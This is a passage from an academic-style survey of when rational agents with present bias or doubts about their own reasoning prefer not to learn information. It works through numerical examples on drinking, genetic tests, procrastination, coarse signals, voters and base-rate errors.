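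Bénabou and Tirole show more generally that, when forgetting is costless, denial is the only equilibrium if present bias is strong, and honesty is the only one if it is mild. At intermediate levels, denial, honesty and partial forgetting are all possible. Denial always leaves the agent worse off on average than honesty if the cost of effort is equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum that would deter even a confident agent. Denial does better only if high costs are rare, so that self-doubt seldom stops someone who really had good news. With β at 0.5, the probability of a given cost has to fall faster than the inverse cube of its size. Advice to think positively therefore helps some people and harms others with the same weakness of will, depending on the work they face.

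Selective forgetting can also lead most people to believe they are better than average, even if they all reason by Bayes' rule. In a numerical example from Bénabou and Tirole's survey, two-thirds of a population get bad news about their ability and three-quarters of those forget it. Half the population then overestimate themselves, and five-sixths believe they are better than average. The able third underestimate themselves because they can't be sure they haven't forgotten bad news, and the two errors cancel out across the population. So if most people rate themselves above average, that alone doesn't show that they reason badly. It also doesn't show that they are protecting their motivation, since they may simply enjoy thinking well of themselves.

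Bénabou and Tirole suggest separating these motives by looking at tasks where talent can replace effort, as when a student only needs to pass an exam. Suppose passing is worth 10 to her, revising costs 2, and β is again 0.5. She revises only if this raises her chance of passing by more than 0.4, although her earlier self would want her to revise for anything above 0.2. If revising is equally likely to add 0.3 or 0.6, she revises because the average is 0.45. But she could learn from a high mark on a practice test that she would probably pass anyway and that revising adds only 0.3, and she would then stop. Someone protecting her motivation should therefore avoid or play down good news before such an exam, whereas someone who wants to think well of herself should welcome it. Psychologists have observed people playing down their past successes in this way, and call this defensive pessimism.

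### Genetic tests and the breakdown of will

Some people refuse genetic tests even when the tests are free and nobody else will see the results. Kuehn and Wambach, in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, explain such refusals with time-inconsistent preferences. They use "will" to mean the strategies people devise to counter their own inconsistency. News of a serious illness may cause these strategies to break down, and the information can then have a negative value.

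A personal rule is one such strategy. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) base such rules on people's reputation with themselves. The following illustration, which is not Kuehn and Wambach's own calculation, uses a simpler rule to show how bad news could destroy a person's will.

Suppose a year of regular exercise takes someone 4 units of effort and soon afterwards brings benefits worth 6. With β at 0.5, she values those benefits at 3 when the effort is due, so she would skip the year if she considered it alone. But she values each later year of exercise at 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. Like the drinker, she follows a rule that treats a single lapse as final, so skipping would gain her 1 now but lose her 1 for each later year in which she would have exercised. She therefore exercises every year.

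If she stays fit enough to exercise from one year to the next with probability s, she can expect s/(1 − s) later years of exercise. The rule holds if this is greater than 1. Suppose a gene lowers s from 0.9 to 0.4, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of carrying it. People without the gene can expect 9 later years and carriers only 0.67, so before any test she expects about 4.8 and keeps exercising. A bad test result would reduce this to 0.67 and she would stop at once, while after a good result she would keep exercising.

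The test therefore can't improve her exercise habits but may end them. If she decides whether to take it just before the exercise year begins, her self at that point would lose about 1.67 from a bad result, or 0.83 on average. If the gene lowered s only to 0.6, she could still expect 1.5 later years and the rule would still hold, so a bad result would not cause this loss. This matches Kuehn and Wambach's emphasis on serious illness. The example assumes that she can do nothing useful with the result. If early treatment were worth more than 0.83 to her on average, she should take the test even though she might stop exercising.

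In *Four Essays on Technological and Organizational Change in Health Care* (2004), Selder also argues that people may decline such information because they fear a breakdown of will, and concludes that this matters for what physicians disclose and what insurers ask. But people could refuse genetic tests for other reasons. Thistle and his co-authors point out that a result may change the insurance contract a person can get, which lowers the value of testing. *Optimal Revelation of Life-Changing Information* (2016) argues that people refuse because they fear a bad result would leave them desperate.

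Worries about insurance should not explain why people avoid the test in Kuehn and Wambach's case, where only the person tested learns the result. Dread is harder to rule out, because it can deter people from a private test too. But dread could stop anyone, whereas a fear of losing the will to continue should mainly affect people following a demanding regime.

### Putting off learning about one's own self-control

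The novelist knows how present-biased she is and is unsure only about her talent. Many people are also unsure about their self-control. *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control* (Christensen and Murooka, 2019) shows how someone can postpone learning about it indefinitely, even though learning is free and would leave her better off.

Their agent has a task to complete and believes, with probability q, that her future selves will have consistent preferences. In each period she can find out whether this is true, but doing so takes the whole period. In the simplest version, she must find out before she can do the task. For example, someone might need to know how well she sticks to plans before setting up her savings.

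In their numerical example, the task costs 1 and brings slightly more than 1.5 one period later. An agent who is in fact inconsistent discounts hyperbolically, giving successive periods the weights

1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, …

Doing the task now is worth just over 0 to her, because 2/3 × 1.5 only just covers the cost. Doing it next period is worth −2/3 + 1/2 × 1.5, or about 0.08, and doing it in two periods is worth −1/2 + 2/5 × 1.5 = 0.1. If she learns about herself now, she expects she will probably do the task next period. If she waits, she expects to learn next period and do the task in two, which she slightly prefers. When next period comes, she faces the same choice and waits again.

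Christensen and Murooka show that she behaves this way if q is above 6/7. If there is a fixed final period, she learns just before it and completes the task at the last moment. Without one, she may never learn or complete the task.

When learning is free, β-type present bias alone does not produce this. β shrinks all future payoffs by the same factor, so from today's point of view, doing a worthwhile task next period is at least as good as doing it in two periods, and the agent has no reason to delay learning. With hyperbolic weights, by contrast, she is more impatient between tomorrow and the day after than between later pairs of days. If learning has any cost, β also gives her a reason to postpone it, though whether she does depends on her other payoffs.

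The model depends heavily on the assumption that the agent revises her beliefs only when she sets aside a period to do so. In the equilibrium where she never learns, an agent with consistent preferences would learn at once, so she would discover her inconsistency after a single postponement if she drew the obvious conclusion. Christensen and Murooka defend the assumption by appealing to limited cognition, and people do excuse the same delay year after year. But someone who occasionally noticed the pattern would eventually stop procrastinating about learning, even if she kept procrastinating about other things.

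They also give an example in which the agent can choose a task without learning about herself first. Someone is deciding between university, which has a high initial cost, and an apprenticeship. She thinks she will probably have enough self-control for university, so every year she plans to go the next year, and she ends up with no further education. If she had known that she lacked the self-control, she would have started the apprenticeship.

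Christensen and Murooka's agent is procrastinating, which differs from strategic ignorance in both cause and effect. She stays ignorant because she wrongly expects to learn soon, and her ignorance keeps her from doing a task she wants done. The novelist correctly foresees that bad news would stop her from writing, so she avoids it and gets the book written. Better foresight would make the agent learn, but it might make a naive novelist stop asking for opinions.

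Offering each person a binding appointment to learn at a later date would distinguish the procrastinator from the novelist. The procrastinator would accept, because she wants to learn, but not yet, whereas the novelist would refuse any appointment that fell before she had finished the book. Without such an offer, an observer could easily confuse them, because both turn down free information. Even a willingness to give up a small reward to avoid learning today doesn't distinguish them, since Christensen and Murooka's agent may do that too.

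## Learning only part of the truth, and guarding against a later self who looks for more

So far, the drinker could either read the whole leaflet or leave it unread, and the novelist could either hear the editor's exact estimate or not ask. A person can often do better by learning only part of the truth. A signal is coarse if several possible facts lead to the same message, as when a doctor tells a patient only that her cholesterol is "fine" or "too high". A coarse signal can include the facts that a person's later self will use well and leave out those that the later self would use against her earlier self.

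Suppose the drink's risk θ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.4 or 0.9. As before, the morning self wants the drink only if θ is below 0.3, while the evening self drinks if θ is below 0.6. Each drink is worth 0.5 × (3 − 10θ), or 1.5 − 5θ, to the morning self.

If she learns nothing, the evening self acts on the average risk, 0.47, and drinks, which is worth −0.83 to the morning self. If she reads the leaflet, the evening self abstains when θ is 0.9 but drinks when it is 0.1 (worth 1) or 0.4 (worth −0.5), so reading is worth (1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.17. She could instead ask a friend to read the leaflet and tell her only whether θ is 0.1. The evening self then drinks if it is and otherwise abstains, because the remaining cases average 0.65. The friend's answer is worth 1/3 = 0.33, as much as she could get by locking the drink away whenever the risk was above 0.3.

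The morning self needs an answer that separates the harmless case from the other two but doesn't distinguish the tempting case from the frightening one. If the friend told her only whether θ is 0.9, the other two cases would average 0.25 and she would drink in both, so the answer would be worth 0.17, the same as the leaflet. If he told her only whether θ is 0.4, she would drink whatever he answered and get −0.83.

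The novelist can use the same method. In the example where θ was 0.2, 0.7 or 0.95, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, not asking the editor was worth 2.125 to her and asking was worth 1.925. She could instead ask him to reply only if the book is hopeless (θ is 0.2). If he doesn't reply, her estimate of θ rises to 0.89 and she writes. This plan is worth 2.225, because she drops the hopeless book without giving up on the difficult one.

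### Warnings that a later self will heed

The friend's answer works because hearing it makes the evening self want to do what the morning self hoped. Mariotti and colleagues build their analysis on this requirement. In their model, an adviser, such as a doctor, knows the consumer's risk and wants what her earlier self wants. The adviser fixes in advance what to tell her at each level of risk, which economists call Bayesian persuasion. The adviser can choose how much to reveal but cannot systematically mislead her, because she knows the plan and uses Bayes' rule to work out what each message implies.

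The doctor needs only two messages, "drink" and "abstain". If two messages both lead the evening self to abstain, the average risk after each is at least 0.6, so it is still at least 0.6 if the doctor merges them. The evening self will follow the doctor's advice if the average risk is at least 0.6 when she advises abstaining and at most 0.6 when she advises drinking.

Mariotti and colleagues show that one of the best rules is always a cutoff, where the doctor advises abstaining if the risk is above some level and drinking if it is below. If a rule advises drinking in 40% of cases, the doctor can instead advise it in the 40% with the lowest risk. People then drink when it does the least harm, so the morning self gains. The average risk in the remaining cases is now higher, so the evening self is at least as willing to abstain when warned.

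The morning self wants the doctor to use a warning cutoff of 0.3. This works if θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because the risks above 0.3 then average 0.65, which is high enough for the evening self to abstain when warned. If θ is instead equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.8, the risks above 0.3 average only 0.55. The evening self would then ignore the warning and always drink, which is worth −0.5 to the morning self. The doctor has to raise the cutoff to 0.4, where the average is exactly 0.6 and the evening self is just willing to abstain. This cutoff is worth 0.25 to the morning self. Full information would be worth 0, because the evening self would drink at every risk up to 0.6.

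The doctor cannot credibly warn a patient whose risk is 0.35, even though the patient's morning self would want the warning. Adding such patients to the warned group would lower its average risk so much that nobody in it would abstain. Mariotti and colleagues describe these people as sacrificed for the sake of those at higher risk. If the highest possible risk were 1 instead of 0.8, the doctor could warn them too, because the patients at highest risk would raise the group's average enough for the warning to frighten everyone in it into abstaining.

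A kind doctor may find this rule hard to keep. When she sees a patient with a risk of 0.35, she knows that a warning would help if the patient believed it. But if patients expect her to warn in such cases, they will take a warning to mean an average risk below 0.6, and her warnings will stop working. Mariotti and colleagues assume that the adviser can commit to the rule. A laboratory that reports only whether a result is above a fixed threshold may keep to the rule better than a sympathetic person.

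A warning given to everyone has the same weakness, because it gives people no information about their own risk. Mariotti and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents dismissed the graphic pictures on cigarette packets as the worst case. They contrast this with warnings against drinking during pregnancy, which seem to have a significant effect, and suggest that a warning is more credible when it is aimed at a narrow group. That may be part of the explanation, but pregnant women also have to abstain for only a few months, and for someone else's sake.

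### How strong the temptation is

The best cutoff depends on β, and a small mistake about β can do a lot of harm. With the cutoff at 0.4, the evening self is only just willing to abstain. If β is 0.49 rather than 0.5, it drinks at any average risk below about 0.61, so it always drinks, even when warned. A cautious doctor would set the cutoff a little higher. At 0.45, the warned cases average 0.625, which is enough to stop the evening self from drinking for any β down to 0.48. If β is 0.5, the rule is still worth 0.21. Giving up 0.04 seems a sensible precaution for anyone unsure how weak her will is going to be.

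With a stronger present bias, the doctor can warn fewer people. If β is 0.4, the evening self abstains only at an average risk of 0.75 or more, so the doctor has to raise the cutoff to 0.7. The probability that the patient drinks when her morning self would rather she didn't rises from one in eight to one in two. Once β falls to 0.375, the evening self would need an average risk of 0.8, which no group of patients reaches, so no warning works.

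Mariotti and colleagues find that a stronger bias does not always cause more harmful consumption. In their model, the first self also has a drink in front of it. A stronger bias makes that self more lenient, so it regards fewer cases as worse than abstaining altogether. If high risks are rare and the bias is already severe, this leniency can outweigh the loss of credible warnings. The apparent improvement comes only from the lower standard, because the long-run harm of each drink is unchanged. In the drink example, the morning self has nothing to drink yet, so its standard stays at 0.3 and a stronger bias can only make things worse.

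When people differ in self-control, Mariotti and colleagues find that the best signal for the population often has three messages, like a traffic light. The same reasoning applies to one person who doesn't know how tired she will be. Suppose any θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and her β will be 0.75 if she is rested or 0.375 if she is tired. She then abstains if the average risk is at least 0.4 when rested, or at least 0.8 when tired. She could ask for a signal that is green when θ is below 0.3, yellow from 0.3 to 0.6 and red above that. Yellow means an average risk of 0.45, so she abstains only if she is rested, while red means 0.8, so she abstains either way.

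If her β when rested is 0.6 instead, she needs an average risk of 0.5 to abstain, and yellow no longer stops her. She can start yellow at 0.4, but then she drinks at some harmful risks whether or not she is tired. Or she can start red at 0.7, which makes yellow enough to stop her when she is rested but means she drinks at more risks when she is tired. The better choice depends on how often she expects to be tired.

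In the two-date example from Mariotti and colleagues, the signal with the best cutoff prevents all harmful consumption, but it beats the better of full information and no information by at most about 0.06. By comparison, refusing information by mistake could mean a loss of about 0.5. Someone in that example who can't find a suitable adviser therefore loses little, provided she chooses correctly between full information and none.

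She should also consider who is advising her. In the example where θ was equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, the uninformed evening self abstained. Suppose a seller puts warning labels on a third of the drinks with a risk of 0.9 and on no others. The average risk of an unlabelled drink is then 0.6, just low enough for the evening self to drink. It therefore drinks five times out of six, which is worth −1.25 to the morning self, even though every label is true and she knows how the seller chooses which drinks to label. Mariotti and colleagues warn that policymakers who overlook self-control problems may mistake such labels from a lobbyist for concern about health.

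### Learning about one question and not another

Even without a helpful adviser, a person can choose which questions to investigate. Benkert and colleagues apply their model of learning to someone who must pick an amount that depends on two unknown facts. She divides her limited capacity for investigation between the two facts, and the weight she gives to one of them may change before she picks the amount.

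Someone deciding how much to offer for a used car might not know how reliable it is or how exciting it is to drive. At home she gives each quality the weight she thinks it deserves, but she knows that in the showroom, with probability p, she will give excitement c times that weight.

Suppose a test drive would show that the car is exciting enough to justify offering £1,000 more, and c is 3. If her preferences change, the test drive leads her to offer £2,000 too much instead of £1,000 too little. Measured as before by squared error, in units of £1,000, the test drive reduces her error by 1 if her preferences stay the same and increases it by 3 if they change. She should skip it if the chance of a change is at least one in four.

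In general, a sophisticated agent learns nothing about the second fact, however much time she has, if

p(c − 1)² ≥ 1.

If the change were certain, c would have to be at least 2 to justify ignorance, the same limit as for the researcher and the decision-maker. If c is 4, a one in nine chance of the change is enough, so a rather unlikely lapse can justify ignorance if it would be extreme enough. If the later self would underreact instead, with c below 1, ignorance is never justified. She still looks into the question but spends less time on it.

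When she does not avoid information completely, she changes how she divides her effort. Suppose she cares equally about reliability and excitement, is equally unsure of both, and has just enough time to halve the variance of her beliefs about one of them. A naive agent divides the time evenly. A sophisticated agent who expects c to be 2 with probability one-half spends about 76% of it on reliability. She can learn about reliability without also learning about excitement only if the two are unrelated. If exciting cars tend to break down, she also learns something about excitement from a mechanic's report on reliability. Benkert and colleagues note that, because of such correlations, even a useful inquiry can have an unwanted side effect.

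Benkert and colleagues find that naivety can be an advantage, but this depends on which self's preferences count. The sophisticated agent does at least as well by the standards of the self who investigates, because she chooses the best division of time for that self. When c is above 1, though, the naive agent can do better by the standards of the self who decides, since she has learned more about something that may now matter more to her. They suggest using the earlier preferences if temptation causes the change in preferences, but the later ones if something like illness or parenthood does. That seems right. A buyer who expected to overreact to child seats once she became a parent, and so avoided learning about them, would probably come to regret it.

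### A later self who keeps looking

All these methods assume that the later self stops learning where the earlier self wanted it to. But once the drinker's evening self hears that θ isn't 0.1, only 0.4 and 0.9 remain, as in the earlier example, where it gained from opening the leaflet. If it reads the leaflet, the friend's answer is worth 0.17 to the morning self, the same as if she had read everything herself. So a later self that goes on to learn the whole truth removes the benefit of the coarse signal but does no further harm.

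A partial leak can do more damage than a complete one. Suppose that after hearing the friend's answer, the evening self sees the seller's labels, which leave two-thirds of the 0.9s unmarked. It then drinks in most of the cases where the friend's answer would have stopped it, and the morning self gets −0.5 on average. Reading the whole leaflet in the morning would have guaranteed her 0.17, since the labels would then tell her nothing new. She does better with the friend's answer than with the leaflet only if she thinks the chance of such a leak is below one in five.

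Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, apply this kind of reasoning to a voter. She now wants to approve a candidate only if his policies are good, but on election day she will also care about scandals. She can choose what her later self learns, for instance by adjusting her news feed, but that self may also come across information she can't predict. Kitano and Yanagita show that she may have reason to find out about the scandals in advance, even though she thinks they shouldn't affect her vote.

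In a simple case of their model, a candidate's policies are equally likely to be good or bad and he is equally likely to be clean or tainted by scandal, independently of his policies. Approving him is worth 1 to the current voter if his policies are good and −1 if they are bad, while rejecting him is worth 0. The later self adds 2 to the value of approving a clean candidate and subtracts 2 for a tainted one. It therefore values approval as follows:

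| Policies | Scandal | Value to current voter | Value to later self |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | clean | 1 | 3 |
| good | tainted | 1 | −1 |
| bad | clean | −1 | 1 |
| bad | tainted | −1 | −3 |

If the later self knew everything, it would approve every clean candidate and reject every tainted one. Half of those it approved would have bad policies, so the current voter would get 0 on average.

Suppose the current voter arranges to learn only about policies. If her later self learns nothing else, it values good policies at 1 on average and bad ones at −1, so it approves only the good ones. The current voter then gets 1/2, the most she can get. But scandal news can now change the later self's mind in either direction, and a slanted source can exploit this.

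When the policies are good, the later self rejects the candidate if it thinks the chance that he is clean is no more than 1/4. A hostile source can achieve this by attacking every tainted candidate and a third of the clean ones. The later self knows that some of the attacks are unfounded, but they are still accurate three times in four. It therefore rejects two-thirds of the candidates with good policies. When the policies are bad, the source can praise every clean candidate and a third of the tainted ones, and the later self approves two-thirds of them. The current voter gets

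1/2 × 1/3 × 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 × 1 = −1/6.

Suppose instead that she learns only about scandals. If the candidate is clean, her later self approves him whatever it finds out about his policies, because approval is worth at least 1 to it. If he is tainted, it likewise rejects him whatever it finds out. Nothing the later self might discover, including anything from the slanted source, can then change its decision, so the current voter gets 0.

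The next table compares what different plans are worth to her, on average, if nothing leaks, if everything leaks, and if the worst possible leak occurs.

| What the current voter learns | Nothing leaks | Everything leaks | Worst leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| Policies only | 1/2 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Scandals only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether both are good, both are bad, or one of each | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
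| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning everything guarantees 0, and no plan can guarantee more, because a leak might always reveal everything. In any problem of this type, full knowledge gives the best guarantee, since it leaves nothing to leak. Kitano and Yanagita take this result from an earlier paper by Dworczak and Pavan on persuasion by a sender who cannot control what else the receiver learns. A person who always prepared for the worst leak would therefore never need to choose ignorance. To justify choosing ignorance, she has to be reasonably confident that she can control what her later self sees.

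### How much depends on fearing the worst

The case for learning only about scandals is weak unless the voter is very pessimistic. If she thinks the worst leak will happen with probability λ and that otherwise nothing will leak, learning only about policies is worth (1 − λ)/2 − λ/6, which is positive when λ is below 3/4. If she fears only that her later self will find out everything, learning about policies is never worse than learning about scandals, and better if there is any chance that nothing leaks.

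A voter who insists on the best guarantee can still do better than learning only about scandals. She could ask a friend whether the candidate is good on both counts, bad on both or good on only one. Her later self approves the first kind of candidate and rejects the second. If he is good on only one count, neither her current self nor her later self cares whether he is approved. This plan gives her 1/4 if nothing leaks and still guarantees her at least 0. Kitano and Yanagita recommend learning only about scandals because that plan needs just two messages, but their more general theorem does not rely on it. If scandals matter enough to the later self, every plan with the best guarantee must reveal something about them, as the friend's answer does.

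The result also requires that scandals matter more to the later self than policies do. If the later self added only 0.5 for a clean image and subtracted only 0.5 for a scandal, it would still approve every candidate with good policies and reject every one with bad policies. Learning only about policies would then guarantee 1/2. In intermediate cases, a clean image can win the later self's approval for a candidate with bad policies, but a scandal can't turn it against one with good policies. The voter then needs to learn only whether the candidate has both bad policies and a scandal. Kitano and Yanagita give news of corruption as an example of evidence that a candidate has both.

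*An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, a preliminary companion paper by Kitano and Yanagita (2026), starts from a person's choices between pairs, each made up of a set of options and a signal. It gives conditions, or axioms, under which she behaves as if she had a list of possible leaks for each signal and judged the signal by the worst leak on its list. The list need not include every possible leak. For instance, she might fear only that her later self will learn everything with some probability. In the voter's case above, that fear alone would never make learning about scandals better than learning about policies. Kitano and Yanagita leave open how generally people with limited fears would choose irrelevant information.

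The companion paper also gives an example of blocking a search by using up its capacity. An app marketplace wants to keep a developer from finding out how much customers would pay, and a rule limits how far the developer's beliefs about customers may move in total. The marketplace can use up the whole allowance by revealing a harmless fact about customers' tastes. A person whose later self has little time to read might similarly fill the evening with harmless detail, though her later self would have to prefer that detail to the leaflet.

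Two of the companion paper's assumptions fit self-control less well. One is that choosing no information at all never leads to a leak. This would raise the −1/3 in the table to 0 and make leaving the leaflet unread completely safe. Kitano and Yanagita acknowledge that the assumption may not suit their example of a person managing her news feed, and suggest interpreting the choice of no information as giving up social media altogether. But someone who gives up social media can still hear about a scandal from coworkers.

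The other assumption is that the leaks she fears don't depend on the options her later self will have. But people search hardest when a temptation is within reach. The evening self opens the leaflet because there is a drink on the table. If the morning self had poured the drink away, she would have little reason to worry about what the evening self might read.

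## When the later self may misread the evidence

The drinker's evening self and the novelist's winter self draw the right conclusions from what they learn, and cause trouble only because they want something their earlier selves did not. But two selves who want the same thing can also conflict over information, if the earlier one doubts that the later one will interpret it correctly.

Suppose a disease affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result to 10% of healthy people. Surgery always cures the disease but lowers a patient's utility by 20 units, while leaving the disease untreated lowers it by 100. The patient should therefore have surgery only if the probability that she is ill is at least 20%.

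Of every 1,000 people who take the test, 9 who are ill and 99 who are healthy test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of illness from 1% to 9/108, or 8.3%, which is too low to justify surgery. A patient who uses Bayes' rule declines surgery whatever the result, so her expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as without the test.

Many people would reason differently. They would notice that the test is right 90% of the time and conclude that a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how rare the disease was to begin with. A patient who commits it has surgery after every positive result, and her expected loss is

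0.108 × 20 + 0.001 × 100 = 2.26,

where the second term covers the one person in a thousand who is ill but tests negative. If she expects to reason this way, she does better to refuse the test, even though it is free and both selves want the same outcome. If she only thinks there is a probability ε that she will commit the fallacy, the test still raises her expected loss by 1.26ε. Any doubt is enough here, because the test is worth nothing even to a careful patient.

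### Doubting one's own reasoning

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth (2023) argues that such doubts can rationally require someone to refuse free and relevant evidence. As Skyrms had noted, Good's theorem assumes that the agent is certain she will update by conditionalization. Neth argues that a reasonable person should not be certain of this, because how she will update is an empirical fact about her future. A stroke could impair her reasoning, and psychological research on common fallacies is evidence that she may commit them too.

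Someone who gave such failures zero probability could also never learn to distrust herself. Suppose she finds out that she has just taken a drug that causes the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a fair coin is due to land tails after landing heads. She ought to become less confident in her future reasoning, but Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. Someone who does allow for such failures can still accept conditionalization. Neth compares her to a runner who plans to finish a 10K race but thinks she might not make it. Even if she in fact updates perfectly, her doubt is still a reason to refuse the evidence.

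In one of Neth's examples, Ann can bet on the second flip of a coin whose bias she does not know. If she watches the first flip, she ought to become two-thirds confident that the second will match it. A small bet on a match wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. By her present standards, the small bet will then be worth 1/3 and the large one −2. But with probability ε she will overreact and take the large bet. (Neth supposes that she becomes 90% confident, but at exactly 90% the two bets are worth the same, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) Watching is worth

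(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

while choosing without watching is worth 0. She should therefore look away if ε is above 1/7. If ε is only 1%, watching is still worth 0.31.

Neth also proves two general results, assuming that the agent's errors are unrelated to which act is really best. This assumption excludes someone like a clairvoyant, who departs from Bayes' rule because she can foresee the next coin flip. The first result is that doubts about updating never make information more valuable. The second is that any such doubt makes some information harmful for some decision. For example, if a message warrants 50% confidence but the later self might become 60% confident, the later self would accept a bet that breaks even at 55%, which the earlier self would expect to lose on average.

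The second result shows only that a harmful decision exists, not that people often face one. Someone with a small ε should still accept most information that bears on her choices.

### Deferring to one's later beliefs

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, known as reflection, that tells people to defer to the beliefs they expect to have later. In symbols,

P(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

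If a person supposes that tomorrow she will be 70% confident of rain, then on that supposition she should be 70% confident now. Her present probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later.

The careful patient meets this condition. She expects to believe 8.3% after a positive result and about 0.1% after a negative one, and these average 1% when weighted by how likely each result is. The patient who ignores base rates will believe 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one, which averages 18.6%. So before taking the test, she can foresee that it will make her much more worried on average, whether or not she is ill. If she deferred to her later beliefs, she would have to believe 18.6% now, though she knows the true rate is 1%. She should instead treat her later self like a badly calibrated thermometer and correct a later belief of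 90% to 8.3%.

Later beliefs can be untrustworthy even if their average matches one's current belief. Suppose Ann knows that a coin is fair but expects to commit the gambler's fallacy. After heads she will think the next flip has a 10% chance of landing heads, and after tails a 90% chance. These average 50%, as they should, but both are wrong.

A person who foresees such errors has good reason to violate reflection. Neth cites the philosopher Ray Briggs, who holds that in all but the most ideal circumstances, people have reason to suspect they will at some point fail to conditionalize. That seems right, so reflection should apply only to later selves whose reasoning the earlier self has no reason to doubt.

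Reflection also helps to identify what Good's theorem requires. If the earlier self would adopt the later self's probabilities on learning what they were, she would also approve of the act the later self chooses based on them. Looking first then cannot make her worse off on average, even if she has no idea how the later self reached its beliefs. This is why a known clairvoyant poses no problem. Someone deciding whether to look should therefore ask whether she would trust her later beliefs about the point that will settle her choice.

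### Different beliefs and different aims

*Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) models a decision-maker who ranks signals, knowing that a second will see the signal and choose an act from a menu. The two may differ in their preferences, their beliefs or both. *An Axiomatic Model of Persuasion* (Jakobsen, 2021) points out that they can be the same person at two points in time. The second decision-maker always uses Bayes' rule, so any difference in belief comes from different starting beliefs.

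The medical test illustrates both kinds of difference. Suppose the later self reasons perfectly but thinks that the disease affects 3% of people. A positive result raises its belief to 21.8%, just enough for surgery. Suppose instead that the later self accepts the 1% figure but dreads the disease and counts it as a loss of 300. It will have surgery at any probability above 6.7%, so the 8.3% probability after a positive result is enough. The earlier self loses the same amount in both cases. The table gives her expected losses, by her own standards, for these and other later selves. None of them has surgery after a negative result.

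| Later self | Choice without the test | Choice after a positive result | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | no surgery | no surgery | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores the base rate | no surgery | surgery | 1 | 2.26 |
| Starts from 3% | no surgery | surgery | 1 | 2.26 |
| Counts the disease as 300 | no surgery | surgery | 1 | 2.26 |
| Starts from 50% | surgery | surgery | 20 | 2.26 |

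In the last row, the later self is so wrong about the disease that it would have surgery without a test. The test now saves the earlier self almost 18 units, because a negative result stops an operation she does not want. As with the drinker, ignorance helps only if the uninformed later self would do the right thing.

Someone watching the three harmful cases would see the same behaviour in each, but the right remedy differs. If the later self only has the wrong starting figure, a doctor can correct it. Telling a frightened patient that the risk is 8.3% changes nothing, because she already knows it and wants surgery anyway. An observer can tell these two cases apart by looking at what each patient would choose if the risk were known. At a known risk of 10%, the patient who counts the disease as 300 would have surgery and the one who started from 3% would not. Jakobsen shows that an observer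 can separate tastes from beliefs in general. The observer can work out both for each decision-maker from the first's ranking of signals for each menu and the second's choices, and can then test whether the two share either.

When two people start with different beliefs, one often has reason to control what the other learns. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study a sender who chooses what evidence a receiver will see. They give conditions under which the sender gains from controlling the evidence for almost every pair of differing starting beliefs, even if the sender would gain nothing were the two to agree. The main condition is that the receiver's action depends only on the expected value he assigns to some quantity, as when someone decides how much to save based on her expected income.

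A later self may also have views about what its earlier self arranges for it to learn. In *Revealed Persuasion*, Jakobsen (2024) takes the side of the receiver, here the later self, and assumes that it shares the starting beliefs of the sender, here the earlier self, but may have different aims. Jakobsen finds that extra information from an independent source can leave the receiver worse off, because the sender may respond by providing much less. The exceptions are when the two have the same aims or exactly opposite ones. If their aims are the same, the sender's evidence already serves the receiver and the extra information makes no difference. If their aims are opposite, extra information can only help the receiver.

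### Too much weight or too little

In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2023) defines underreaction to evidence as moving only part of the way from the old belief to the one that Bayes' rule warrants, and overreaction as moving too far. Someone who underreacts never does worse on average with a free signal than with none, a result that Whitmeyer credits to Morris and Shin and to Braghieri. For anyone who overreacts, there are some decisions in which information makes them worse off, and the loss can be arbitrarily large.

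Underreaction is harmless because it never leads to a bad switch. Suppose news persuades a stubborn person to give up the act she would have chosen without it. The new act's advantage over the old one changes at a steady rate as her belief moves. It was zero or negative at her old belief and is positive at her new one, so it would be even larger if she had updated fully. Her only possible mistake is therefore to keep the old act when she should have switched, which leaves her no worse off than if she had heard nothing.

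In Whitmeyer's example of overreaction, an act yields 20 in a good state and −30 in a bad one, so it is worth taking only if the good state is at least 60% likely. The two states are initially equally likely. A signal either reveals the bad state or raises the probability of the good one to about 56%. A Bayesian declines either way and gets 0. Someone whose belief jumps to 62.5% when the signal is encouraging then takes the act, so their average loss is about 1.7.

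A stubborn person fails to conditionalize, and Neth proves that any such failure makes some information harmful. This is compatible with the result about underreaction because Neth's proof uses a bet that lapses unless a particular message arrives. Suppose a message should raise someone's confidence in a claim from 50% to 70%, but she stops at 60%. She is offered a bet against the claim that wins 13 or loses 7 and counts only if the message arrives. At 70% the bet is worth −1, so her earlier self would decline it. After the message, she values it at +1 and accepts. If the same bet counted whatever the message, she would have accepted it at 50% without any news, and the message could not have made things worse. Few everyday decisions depend on which message arrives, so information usually poses little risk to people who know they are stubborn.

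Someone who misreads evidence may still do better with a rougher version of it. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, a person considering the same act always moves halfway from her prior belief to the correct one. One signal is equally likely to leave the correct probability of the good state at 0, 62.5% or 87.5%. She takes the act only after the best message, because after the middle one her belief reaches only 56%. A coarser signal merges the two favourable messages into one, which makes the correct probability 75%. Her belief then reaches 62.5%, so she takes the act whenever the merged message arrives. The coarser signal is worth 5 to her and the finer one only about 4.6.

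Whitmeyer proves that this problem is almost unavoidable for rules that distort correct beliefs in the same way regardless of the signal that produced them. If more information always leaves an agent who uses such a rule at least as well off, and every genuine improvement in a signal is useful for some decision, then the rule is Bayes' rule. Without the second requirement, a few other rules qualify. One is never to change one's mind. When there are only two possible states, another is to update correctly but stop short of extreme beliefs, for instance by never becoming more than 95% sure.

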